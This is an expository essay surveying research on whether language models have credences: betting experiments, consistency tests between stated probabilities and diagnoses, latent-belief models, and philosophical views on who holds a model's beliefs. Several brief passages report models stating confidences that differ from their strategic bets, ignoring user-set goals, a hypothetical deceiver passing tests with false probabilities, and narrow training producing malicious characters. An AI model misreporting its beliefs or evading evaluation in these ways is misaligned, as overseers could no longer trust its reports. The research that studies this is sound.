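*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* describes 2024 experiments that asked models to name fair betting odds for their own answers to questions about causes. When the request was brief, GPT-4o gave odds of 1 to 1 in 81% of cases, implying that each answer was as likely to be wrong as right. The odds from GPT-4-turbo and Mistral were not significantly related to the accuracy of their answers or to their stated confidence.

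Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, offered models bets on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They took each model's probability both from the figure it stated and from the next-token probabilities of "T" and "F". Then they gave the model an imaginary $100 and a market price, and told it to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

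A bettor who maximises expected money should put the whole $100 on whichever side looks underpriced. One who maximises the logarithm should follow the Kelly criterion, a gamblers' formula for the size of a stake. If a $1 ticket on "yes" costs m and her probability p is higher than m, she should stake this share of her money:

(p − m) / (1 − m).

With a probability of 0.554 and a price of 0.454, that is 0.1 / 0.546, so she should bet $18.30.

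Five of the seven models were from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and two from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash). Under either goal and with either kind of probability, each model bet on the side its probability favoured at most 79% of the time. Choosing sides by coin toss would achieve about 50%, and the GPT models often did worse than that. The bets were also poorly sized. When the goal was the logarithm of money, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

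The models could mostly do the arithmetic. Pal and colleagues also had them bet on a fair coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75, and every model except Gemma chose the right side each time. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models also got the bet sizes exactly right, even though one worked example in the prompt wrongly gave a bet of $13.30 where the Kelly formula gives $40. On Metaculus questions, each model mostly chose the same side under both goals, so the bets were not random, but a model that always bought "yes" would also choose the same side under both goals.

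Some of the mismatches probably come from how the researchers measured belief. A model with a credence of 0.30 in an event that the market prices at 0.20 should bet on "yes". But like the weather forecaster who may answer only yes or no, it might give "T" a probability of 0.05, and the researchers would then expect a bet on "no". This can't explain the mismatches between bets and stated probabilities, but those may have another source. The betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate and showed it the market price, which the earlier question had not. The bet may therefore have followed a new estimate, in which case the model's opinions would be unstable but would still guide its bets. Pal and colleagues accept that some of the inconsistencies may come from poor elicitation.

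They also tested a decision that involves no money. After a model had answered a question, they told it that the answer was wrong, or asked whether it was sure, and recorded whether it changed its answer. A model that acts on its confidence should defend an answer more often when it is more confident in it. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the rate of defending always rises with confidence, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. The GPT models, which often bet against their own probabilities, were the most consistent of the seven on this test. Their confidence seems to influence some of their decisions, even if it doesn't reliably influence their bets.

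Good calibration did not make the models bet more consistently. With next-token probabilities, the better calibrated models tended to bet against their beliefs more often, though a correlation among seven models may well be due to chance. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) explains that a model can act in line with probabilities that are badly wrong, or state accurate probabilities and ignore them when it acts.

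### Stakes as a signal of confidence

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) let models decide how much to risk. Six models answered 100 mathematical questions. Three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, then predicted whether each answer was right. In half of the runs, they also started with a million units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction at even odds. They learned the results after each of four rounds. This was a small pilot, with nine runs and 5,400 predictions in each condition.

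| Stake in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco concludes that the stakes reveal the models' confidence, but large stakes went with correct predictions partly because the models had more coins to bet in later rounds, when their predictions were also more accurate. In the first round a model had a million coins for 150 bets, so its average stake could not exceed about 6,700. By the last round it had 4.3 million on average, which allowed about 28,700. Between those rounds, the share of correct predictions rose from 75% to 87% as the models learned which of the six were weak. Large stakes would therefore go with correct predictions even if a model staked the same amount on every bet within a round. But this can't account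 for the largest bets, which were right more often than even the last round's predictions. The models must have had some way of picking out the safer predictions, if only by noticing which answers came from the stronger models.

The pilot doesn't show whether stakes match stated probabilities, because Todasco didn't ask the models for probabilities. Stakes are also hard to convert into probabilities. At even odds, a bet of s coins on a prediction with probability p has an expected gain of (2p − 1) × s. An agent who cared only about expected gain would stake the maximum on its safest predictions until its money ran out, and a single coin on each of the others. The models spread their money more evenly, as a cautious gambler would. To work out a credence from such a stake, we would need to know how cautious the gambler is.

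### What imaginary stakes leave open

Economists usually pay the people in their experiments, so that a careless choice costs them money. Nobody can pay a language model in this way. Pal and colleagues mention in their prompt that no real money is changing hands, and Todasco admits having done very little to convince the models that LLMCoin mattered. In Jessica's imaginary seminar, even the speaker who defends attributing beliefs to models doubts that a model would react to a scoring rule in its prompt, because it doesn't experience rewards as a person does.

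Bets for imaginary stakes can still be informative. People who play poker for matchsticks bet more on good hands than on bad ones, because they want to win. We can't assume the same of a model that plays for LLMCoin. This is the problem of fixing belief and desire jointly, which Ada, Ben and Cleo illustrated, and it makes a mismatch between report and bet ambiguous. Suppose the model that writes 70% for rain refuses to buy the ticket at 60p. A buyer gains 40p if it rains and loses 60p if it doesn't. If the model cares only about expected money, it is not acting on a credence of 0.7. But if losing a penny matters twice as much to it as gaining one, buying is worth

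0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 2 × 0.6 = −0.08,

and a credence of 0.7 requires it to refuse. A match is ambiguous for the same reason. A model with no opinion about the weather might buy the ticket simply because it tends to accept offers.

Pal and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by telling the models what to maximise, which works only if the models adopt that goal. According to *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), another recent study found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of those the user specifies. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), some models wrote that their bets were strategic and differed from their actual confidence.

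### Near-rational agents with unknown desires

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops a test that doesn't require the researcher to know the model's preferences. The test checks whether a reasonable agent whose credences matched the stated probabilities could have made the model's choices, given some set of preferences. If no set of preferences would make this possible, the stated probabilities are not the credences behind the choices.

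An agent who always maximised expected utility would be too strict a standard, since people make mistakes and language models choose their words partly at random. Yamin and colleagues therefore consider a broader class, "perturbed utility maximisers". Such an agent settles on a probability of taking each action. It chooses these probabilities to make the following total as large as possible:

Σ λₐ × EU(a) − C(λ).

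Here λₐ is the probability of taking action a, EU(a) is the expected utility of that action according to the agent's own credences, and C(λ) is a cost that depends only on the probabilities chosen. Without the cost, the agent would take the best action every time. The cost must be strictly convex, meaning that a weighted average of two different sets of probabilities always has a lower cost than the same weighted average of their costs. This gives the agent a reason to spread its choices across actions.

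When C is the negative entropy Σ λₐ × log λₐ, the agent's choices follow the formula that turns a language model's raw scores into token probabilities at temperature 1, with expected utilities in place of the scores. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 5 from having an umbrella when it rains or from not having one when it is dry, and 0 otherwise. If its credence in rain is 0.7, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 3.5 and leaving it has 1.5, so the agent takes it 88% of the time. If its credence is 0.9, it takes the umbrella 98% of the time. Other choices of C describe agents who dislike departing from a habit or who find it tiring to pay attention.

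Yamin and colleagues prove that every agent in this class meets two conditions. The first, which they call sufficiency, is that the agent's credence contains all the information about the outcome that its action reveals. The second, monotonicity, is that the agent's choices shift in only one direction as its credence rises.

### How an action can reveal more than a report

Suppose a model examines the records of 200 patients and states a 30% probability of heart disease for each. In separate conversations, it has to diagnose the same patients, and it declares 40 of them ill and 160 healthy. The table gives two invented ways the facts might turn out.

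| The model's diagnosis | Patients | Actually ill, case A | Actually ill, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40 | 12 (30%) | 24 (60%) |
| Healthy | 160 | 48 (30%) | 36 (22.5%) |
| Total | 200 | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |

The stated probability is perfectly calibrated in both cases. In case A, the diagnoses give no information about who is ill beyond the stated 30%, so the model may have chosen the 40 patients at random. In case B, the patients it declares ill are almost three times as likely to be ill as the others. An agent whose only information was "30%" for every patient could not have picked them out, so something in the records must have influenced the model's diagnoses without influencing its stated probability.

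This holds whatever the agent wants. It might dread missing an illness or dislike alarming people, but those desires would affect its decisions about all 200 patients in the same way, because it has the same credence about each of them. The model would also pass if its 30% were badly wrong, for example if half of the patients in each row turned out to be ill.

### How choices should move

Monotonicity is simple when the model has only two actions. If it is more likely to diagnose illness at a stated probability of 40% than at 20%, it should not be less likely to do so at 60% than at 40%. Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer, or decline to make a diagnosis. With this third action, we also need to know what deferring is worth.

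The test scores each action by how much more the agent values it when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, answering "healthy" scores 0, deferring scores 0.5 and answering "ill" scores 1. The average score of the model's choices should rise with its stated probability of illness, as it does in this invented example.

| Stated probability | "Healthy" | Defer | "Ill" | Average value |
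|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| High | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.825 |

The researchers don't know the real values, so a program searches for the values that make the smallest rise as large as possible. That smallest rise is the monotonicity margin. Here the program would put deferring at about 0.59, and both rises would be about 0.39. If the margin is positive, the choices shift steadily with the stated probability for at least one set of desires, and if it is negative, no set of desires fits the choices. For example, if the model made the same mixture of choices at low and high probabilities but a different one in the middle, the average could not rise at both steps.

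### Results in four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues tested three 2025 models, GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, in four medical settings. Two settings use real data, from heart records at Columbia University Medical Center and a US telephone survey about diabetes. The other two, on fever in children and colic in crying infants, use probability networks that a paediatric specialist built. In each setting, the models saw each of 200 patient descriptions five times. They gave the probability and the diagnosis in separate conversations, so they couldn't derive one from the other.

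Every combination of model and setting showed a statistically significant violation of sufficiency. To measure how large the violations were, the researchers trained one program to predict who was ill from the stated probability alone, and another to do so from both the stated probability and the model's decision. If the stated probability were sufficient, adding the decision would not improve the predictions. The table gives the percentage by which adding it reduced their squared error.

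| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Colic | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

The decisions added a good deal of information about heart disease for all four models, and Llama's also did so for colic and diabetes. In the other cases they added less or nothing, and the averages for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning could be due to chance. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the violations, so a distorted scale alone does not explain them.

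The models did better on monotonicity. The margin was clearly positive in 9 of the 16 combinations, and in 6 others the data were compatible with a margin of zero. Only Llama's choices about fever clearly violated the condition, with a margin of −0.011. Llama also had the largest margin, 0.266, for colic. Every model's margin for diabetes was close to zero.

The researchers conclude that the stated probabilities are imperfect summaries of what the models act on, but that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. Bryan Wilder, one of the researchers, goes further in *do llms have beliefs*, writing that it is useful to describe language models as having beliefs in simple tasks like these, though more complicated settings would strain the idea more. The heart disease results are a reason for some caution about calling the discrepancies small, because even GPT-5 with high reasoning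 left information out of its stated probabilities that reduced the error by a tenth.

Acting on stated probabilities is also different from having coherent ones. Yamin and colleagues checked the stated probabilities against the law of total probability, as Potash did, by withholding one fact about each patient. The models departed from this law by more than a statistical program trained on the data did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do better on this test.

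### What passing and failing establish

Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and monotonicity are together all that one can test from the outside without assumptions about utility. If a model meets both conditions, some near-rational agent with exactly the stated credences would behave the same way on those patients. The proof relaxes the requirement on the cost from strictly convex to convex. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute the model's report than to proving it true. A sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass by stating false probabilities and choosing as if it believed them.

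Some much simpler systems also pass. A system that writes a random number between 0 and 1 and then picks a random diagnosis satisfies sufficiency perfectly, because neither output depends on the patient. Its choices don't move in the wrong direction as its reports change, because the two are unrelated. A clearly positive margin would rule out such a system, but 7 of the 16 combinations did not have one. A model that makes the same decision about every patient also satisfies sufficiency trivially, which may be why GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scores 0.0 in both tests on diabetes.

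Allowing any desires also weakens the monotonicity test. A model would pass even if it declared more patients healthy as its stated probability of illness rose, because an agent that wanted its diagnoses to be wrong would do the same. The bets in Pal and colleagues' experiment that went the wrong way more often than not might count as orderly by this standard. We can call them mistakes only if we assume that the model is trying to win.

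Failing the test doesn't prove that a model lacks credences either. When the researchers repeated the question about a patient, the models' reports varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model's credence that a patient is ill is accurate, at 0.2 for half of the patients and 0.6 for the others, but it sometimes reports 40% for patients of both kinds. If it diagnoses illness whenever its credence is above 0.5, then among the patients it rated at 40%, 60% of those it declares ill are ill, against 20% of the others. The model violates sufficiency because its reports are noisy, even though it always acts on its credences. Averaging several reports about each patient before comparing them with the decisions would show how much of the violation is due to noise.

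### Desires that depend on the evidence

The test's one assumption about utility is that it depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because otherwise we could explain any behaviour without mentioning beliefs, by saying that the agent wants to do exactly what it does for each record.

But the restriction excludes some sensible agents. A doctor might give every patient in a group a 30% probability of illness, when the actual rate is 20% among the young patients and 40% among the old ones. She thinks that missing an illness is worse in a young patient, so she diagnoses the young as ill and the old as healthy. The patients she diagnoses as ill are then less likely to be ill than the others, so her diagnoses carry information about who is ill, and she violates sufficiency. Yet 30% is her real credence about each patient, and she acts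 on it.

Yamin and colleagues reply that the data could not distinguish an agent with beliefs about illness from one whose preferences happen to track illness through the patient's features. They choose to count any information about illness in the agent's decisions as part of its beliefs. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, where the patient's age shouldn't affect which answer is best, but it would be less reasonable for a decision about surgery, because the value of an operation often depends on age as well as disease.

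### Whether an instructed choice is an action

One might object that these choices aren't the model's own. A person takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry, whereas a model writes "Decision: Yes" because a user told it to complete a form. But a student in an exam also chooses answers on instruction and still relies on what she believes, so being told to choose isn't the problem. Nor is the fact that the model's output is text, since an assistant that runs commands on a computer can delete files by writing text.

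A better version of the objection is that the choice in Yamin and colleagues' experiment was almost a second question about probability, with two possible answers instead of a percentage. They asked the model what it would decide if it had to, and explained that "yes" means the patient is *likely* to have the disease. Agreement between the choice and the stated probability would then show that the model's reports are consistent, but not that a credence guides its actions. The option to defer is more like a real decision, because whether to use it depends on how bad a wrong diagnosis would be as well as on how likely it is. But they asked only whether the model *can* decide, and didn't mention any consequences.

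Choices in games are harder to mistake for reports, because the best move depends on the payoffs as well as on what the player believes. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) asked models for their beliefs about the hidden state of games such as Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, and checked whether their moves were the best responses to those beliefs. Where a model's moves responded to the state of the game at all, they agreed with its stated beliefs more often than chance, by 19 percentage points for Qwen and 17 for Mistral. OLMo's moves agreed slightly less often than chance. However, the prompt for beliefs told the models to assume an opponent whom nobody could exploit, and the prompt for moves didn't, so a model may have had a different opponent in mind when it chose its move. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that models in text-based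 grid worlds often represented their situation more reliably than their moves reflected it.

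## Tests for a single degree of belief behind many answers

Most of the experiments with bets and diagnoses compared a model's stated probability with one kind of decision, but a credence should explain more than that. If we know that someone is fairly sure it will rain, we can predict from that alone that she will say rain is likely, take an umbrella, move a picnic indoors and turn down a bet on a dry day. In September 2026, Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number could predict a language model's answers to many questions about the same case.

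### One hidden number for each case

Suppose a patient may have kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, that is higher the more strongly it believes the patient is ill. They infer z from the model's answers, much as an examiner infers a pupil's ability from the questions he gets right. If the model recommends screening when the instructions set the bar at a probability of 5% or 10%, but not at 20% or 33.3%, then z is probably between 0.10 and 0.20. We can then predict that the model will write a figure in that range when asked for a probability.

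Predictions like this need rules that connect z with the answers. For a choice between yes and no, the rule is

logit P(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z), with β above 0.

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log(z / (1 − z)). The numbers α and β describe how the model treats one question and are the same for every patient. Together they set a threshold, the value of z at which yes and no are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the probability of a yes changes there. Suppose the threshold is 1/3, which is odds of 1 to 2. A z of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, or twice the threshold odds. If β is 1, the odds of a yes are then 2 to 1, so the model says yes 67% of the time. If β is 5, they are 2⁵ = 32 to 1, and it says yes 97% of the time. For a patient with a z of 0.2, the model says yes 33% of the time if β is 1 and 3% if β is 5.

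The rule for stated probabilities is

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ).

This is a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose average is z, and the figures scatter less as φ increases. If z is 0.3, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when φ is 20 and 5 when φ is 83. The rule also sets the scale of z, which could otherwise be any number that rises with the strength of the model's opinion.

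The rules treat the answers as independent of one another once z is fixed. If we knew z, learning that the model had accepted a bet on the patient's illness would not help us predict whether it would recommend screening. So z has to account for all the agreement between the model's answers about a case.

The test would mean nothing if the rules could take any form. If a model made 13 decisions about a patient by tossing a coin, we could record them in the number 0.0110100110101 and adopt the rule that the model says yes to each question if the corresponding digit is 1. One hidden number would then fit the coin tosses perfectly. Smolin and Wilder rule this out by requiring every answer to rise steadily with z, as it would if z were a degree of belief and the model had reasonably stable aims. They found that neither more flexible rules nor a second hidden number noticeably improved the predictions.

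### Sixteen questions about each case

The study covers 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, each model sees a person's age, weight, smoking habits and similar details from a US health survey, and judges whether the person has chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of language models playing Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to find them and vote them out. The model being tested sees what one innocent player could see, and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In the third, the model reads two versions of a social science survey and judges which one produced the higher average response.

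Three of the 16 questions about each case ask how likely something is. The model answers one with a number, one on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing a range of probabilities. Another question asks for a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening. The remaining twelve ask for decisions that come in groups of three, and the three in each group should always get the same answer from someone who cares only about expected points or costs. For kidney disease, one group looks like this:

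- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Consider a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing the disease costs twice as much as screening a healthy person.

If p is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected gain of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3. In the question about costs, the expected cost is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening has the lower expected cost when p is above 1/3. In general, a gain or cost of r gives a threshold of 1/(r + 1). The other three groups use r values of 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. A model with a credence of 0.25 should therefore answer no to all three questions above and yes to all nine of the others.

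Smolin and Wilder tested nine models: GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 in sizes of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B, which dates from 2024. They dropped any case in which a program couldn't read all 16 of a model's answers. This usually removed few cases, but it removed 37% of Llama's Werewolf games.

### How well one number predicts the answers

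For each model and domain, the researchers fitted the rules to most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. In one test, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict all 13 decisions. In another, they inferred z from the decisions and predicted the answers about probability.

They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases, such as two patients, to which the model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and z accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed the models' ranking on a general index of capability. All the models became more likely to say yes as z rose, but the tendency was slight and noisy in the weak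 models, while the strong ones came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed threshold.

Those predictions relied on having seen how the model treated the same question in other cases. A stricter test removes this help by writing the instructed threshold τ into the rule and using one α and one β for every question:

logit P(yes | z) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ)).

For example, Smolin and Wilder could then fit the rule to bets and stated thresholds and predict the model's choices about costs. They could also fit it to two domains and predict the third, or change the framing and the domain together. Concordance for the most capable models was still close to 1, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. For the weaker models, these predictions were much less accurate than the earlier ones. An observer seems to need to learn a weak model's habits for each type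 of question to predict its answers.

The researchers also asked how much of this an observer could learn from a single stated probability. For example, all the other answers together might predict a decision with a concordance of 0.90, and the stated probability alone with 0.86. Since guessing achieves 0.5, the stated probability would capture 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%, of the available predictive power. For the best models, the figure was over 90%. It was considerably lower for weak models, whose answers were less orderly and whose stated probabilities summarized them less well. Researchers who simply ask a strong model for a percentage therefore lose little predictive power, at least on one-off judgements like these.

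Yamin and colleagues had found that models' diagnoses contained information about heart disease that their stated probabilities left out. Smolin and Wilder ran the same check with the inferred z and found little leftover information in the capable models' decisions, less than 5% by their measure. But they inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were checking, so z already contained some of that decision's information, which made their test easier to pass than Yamin and colleagues' test.

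### Bets, thresholds and costs

The groups of three matching questions show whether a model's choices depend on how a problem is framed. For each model, Smolin and Wilder estimated the z at which it switched from no to yes and compared this with the instructed threshold. They illustrate the results with Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions, and framing made little difference to the strongest models. Weaker models followed the instructions less closely, and their thresholds shifted with the framing. They often needed a higher z to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent question without one.

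A model that behaves like this might still be rational. Like the model that refused to pay 60p for a ticket on rain, it may turn down a bet with a positive expected gain because it gives more weight to losing a point than to gaining one. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible explanation and take no position on whether the framing effects are irrational. But risk aversion couldn't justify misapplying the explicit threshold, because the instruction to screen at 33.3% includes no gains or losses.

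Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. A nurse, for example, might know which of her patients worry her most without ever having put a percentage on any of them. She turns that worry into an answer by one habit when someone asks her for a probability, another when someone offers her a bet, and a third when someone tells her to screen everyone above a certain risk. All her answers rise and fall with her worry, so one number per patient predicts them fairly well. But the bets she accepts may be inconsistent with the percentages she gives, because she didn't work out either from the other.

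Credences in this sense would be more like rankings than like the numbers that the probability axioms govern. The suggestion is plausible for a model whose answers all follow the same ranking closely. It is weaker for the models at the bottom of the range, whose choices are only faintly related to z. Three unconnected habits would also produce a faint common ranking if each depended on something obvious, such as a patient's age. The paper describes even less capable models as having degrees of belief when it reports the framing results, but its closing discussion says that early language models "are not necessarily productively viewed as having beliefs".

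### Whether a good predictor has to be a belief

Age raises a problem for the strong models too. A hospital could write a program that awards points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure, converts the total into a risk, and answers all 16 questions from that number. The number would predict the program's answers perfectly, and a functionalist might still count it as a very simple credence. But the hospital could instead use a separate program for each question, each written by a different programmer from the same list of risk factors. These programs would share no stored number, yet a single z would still predict their answers well, because patients rated as high-risk by one program would be rated as high-risk by the others. In that case z measures how ill the patient appears, and we don't need a state shared by the programs to explain their answers.

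The predictions for new framings count against this explanation of the strong models' results. If the models had sixteen separate habits, an observer usually couldn't predict their choices about costs from their choices about bets. Something has to combine an estimate of the risk with the payoffs given in the instructions, which is what credences are supposed to do.

However, every question asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering. A capable model could write "perhaps 12%" each time, compare that with the threshold, and answer accordingly. The 16 answers would then agree because the model makes roughly the same estimate each time it reads the patient's details. The estimate would still be more than a report, because it determines the recommendation within each conversation. But someone who is good at textbook problems, and has no opinion about the patient until a question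 requires one, would answer the same way. Asking the same questions without letting the model reason first would show whether the agreement depends on the written estimate.

Perhaps none of this matters to an interpretationist, who holds, as Lederman and Mahowald define the view, that a system has beliefs if that hypothesis explains its behaviour well. Wilder adds that the hypothesis needs some standard of rationality, because any behaviour is consistent with sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. The requirement that answers rise steadily with z is one such standard. But the paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

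Such a sceptic could still accept that the model has what the philosopher David Chalmers calls "quasi-beliefs". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he argues that language models have quasi-beliefs, meaning roughly that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs, whether or not they do. High concordance is good evidence that a model has quasi-credences about kidney disease. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. How urgent that decision is depends on our purpose. Quasi-beliefs are enough for predicting whether the model will recommend screening, but not for establishing whether it lied about the patient, if lying requires a belief.

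### The network, the hardware or the conversation

If z measures a credence, something must hold that credence. What we count as the holder affects the results of earlier tests, as the Bergen example shows. Suppose a network gives rain a probability of 70% in one conversation and 40% in another, with the same evidence in both.

| Possible holder of the credence | What the 70% and the 40% would mean |
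|---|---|
| The trained network | One holder contradicts itself |
| Each conversation | Two holders disagree |
| A character within one conversation | Two holders disagree, and a conversation in which the character changes has more than one |
| A character wherever it appears | One holder contradicts itself if the same character speaks in both conversations |

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) detail Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the network. A trained network is an abstract function, like a formula, which need not be running anywhere. It stays the same while a conversation changes, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description fits it. The second reason matters most for credences, because a network with frozen weights can't learn that black clouds have gathered over Bergen. If it were the holder, it could never follow the rule for evidence.

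The computers that run the network do change, but they are poor candidates too. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, and a single chip often works on many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore favours a virtual entity. According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, he compares it to the shopping cart on a retailer's website. Machines in several countries may maintain the cart together, but it is still one real cart and keeps its contents.

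Goldstein and Lederman use interpretationism to reach a similar view in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). As Beckmann and Butlin explain their method, we should look for the entities whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing fairly simple and coherent beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than we need to. The network as a whole fails this test because its behaviour is too varied. A single conversation does better because it mostly behaves as if it wanted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals the prompt gives it.

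The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees with all of these proposals. A network produces text one token at a time, and Beckmann and Butlin report his argument that little connects one step to the next except the transcript and the shared weights. He thinks this is too little for any lasting subject, and calls the apparent conversation partner an illusion. If he is right, no credence lasts long enough for evidence to revise it. A later step could only take the earlier text as input and produce a new estimate.

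Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over from one step to the next. As the network processes each token, it stores numerical summaries of what it has computed, which later steps can retrieve. In Llama 3 70B, the step at the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate channels from earlier steps. Some of this stored material resembles a plan. In a 2025 experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal signal for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the new line, which ended in "rabbit". In principle, a network could also estimate the chance of rain when it reads about the clouds, and use that estimate in several later answers without writing it down.

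This reply also gives Beckmann and Butlin a reason to disagree with Chalmers about services that switch models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers identifies the holder with a thread, which continues as long as each model takes over the conversation from the one before, so the same holder survives the switch. But the new network can't use the old one's stored summaries, so it has to read the transcript from the beginning and create its own. If the first network wrote 70% for rain, that figure will be in the transcript, but the second network's own estimate might be 40%. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a new mind has taken over. Their way of counting minds seems better when credences are at issue, because the change from 70% to 40% would not be a response to any evidence about the weather.

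### Characters

A network that predicts stories has to keep track of what the characters believe. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the network has to represent Linda's confidence in David, without having to share it. The helpful assistant can be seen as another character the network has learned to write. A stated probability of 70% would then be the assistant's opinion, and not necessarily the network's.

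Characters that changed with every prompt would be poor candidates for having credences. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a few characters are stable. They cite a 2026 study that had three open models answer questions in 275 different roles, from analyst to ghost, and compared their internal activity. In one, Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between the roles. The most important dimension was how far a role was from the default assistant. In the same study, a long conversation gradually drew a model into a character that claims to be conscious, which Beckmann and Butlin call "Aura", a name they take from Chalmers. Goldstein and Lederman's short list of desires would not predict Aura's behaviour well. Other studies found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, could turn it into a broadly malicious character.

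Beckmann and Butlin develop two views from this. On one view, the holder is a character within one conversation, so when the model switches from the assistant to Aura, one mind replaces another. A natural objection is that people survive changes of character. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod passed through his brain in an accident, but he was still the same man and kept his old memories. Aura also has access to everything the network stored while writing as the assistant.

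In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had turned it into the character Aura. They then altered the stored summaries of its earlier replies to move them towards the assistant, without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a language model. The result, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that a character persists partly through the network's stored states, as a credence might, and not only through the text.

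On Beckmann and Butlin's other view, the holder is the set of mechanisms in the running network that produce a given character, so Aura is one mind in every conversation where she appears. But nothing she learns in one conversation reaches the others. If one user credibly tells her that a factory has closed and another credibly tells her that it is still open, she will have both a high and a low credence in the closure at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. That comparison works when the evidence differs, but it doesn't apply to the 70% and the 40% for rain, because those two conversations had the same evidence.

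A change of character may also matter less for credences than for desires. Aura and the assistant want different things, but both might put the chance of rain at 70%. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 study in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal signals for truth and falsehood stayed largely the same. Models that narrow training had made malicious showed broader changes. So a network that plays a Victorian naturalist may only be writing down his opinions. We would have reason to speak of a new believer only if a deeper change affected what the network treats as true.

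### Branching conversations

Wilder asks whether a network is better seen as a platform for many agents or as one agent beneath all the characters. To make the question easier to test, Smolin and Wilder started several conversations from the same reasoning and measured how closely the answers agreed. They asked a model, either Gemma 3 12B or DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about each case five separate times, for example about how likely a player was to be a werewolf. They then continued each piece of reasoning in five separate runs and asked for a numerical probability in each. With 30 cases, this gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 stated probabilities for each model and domain.

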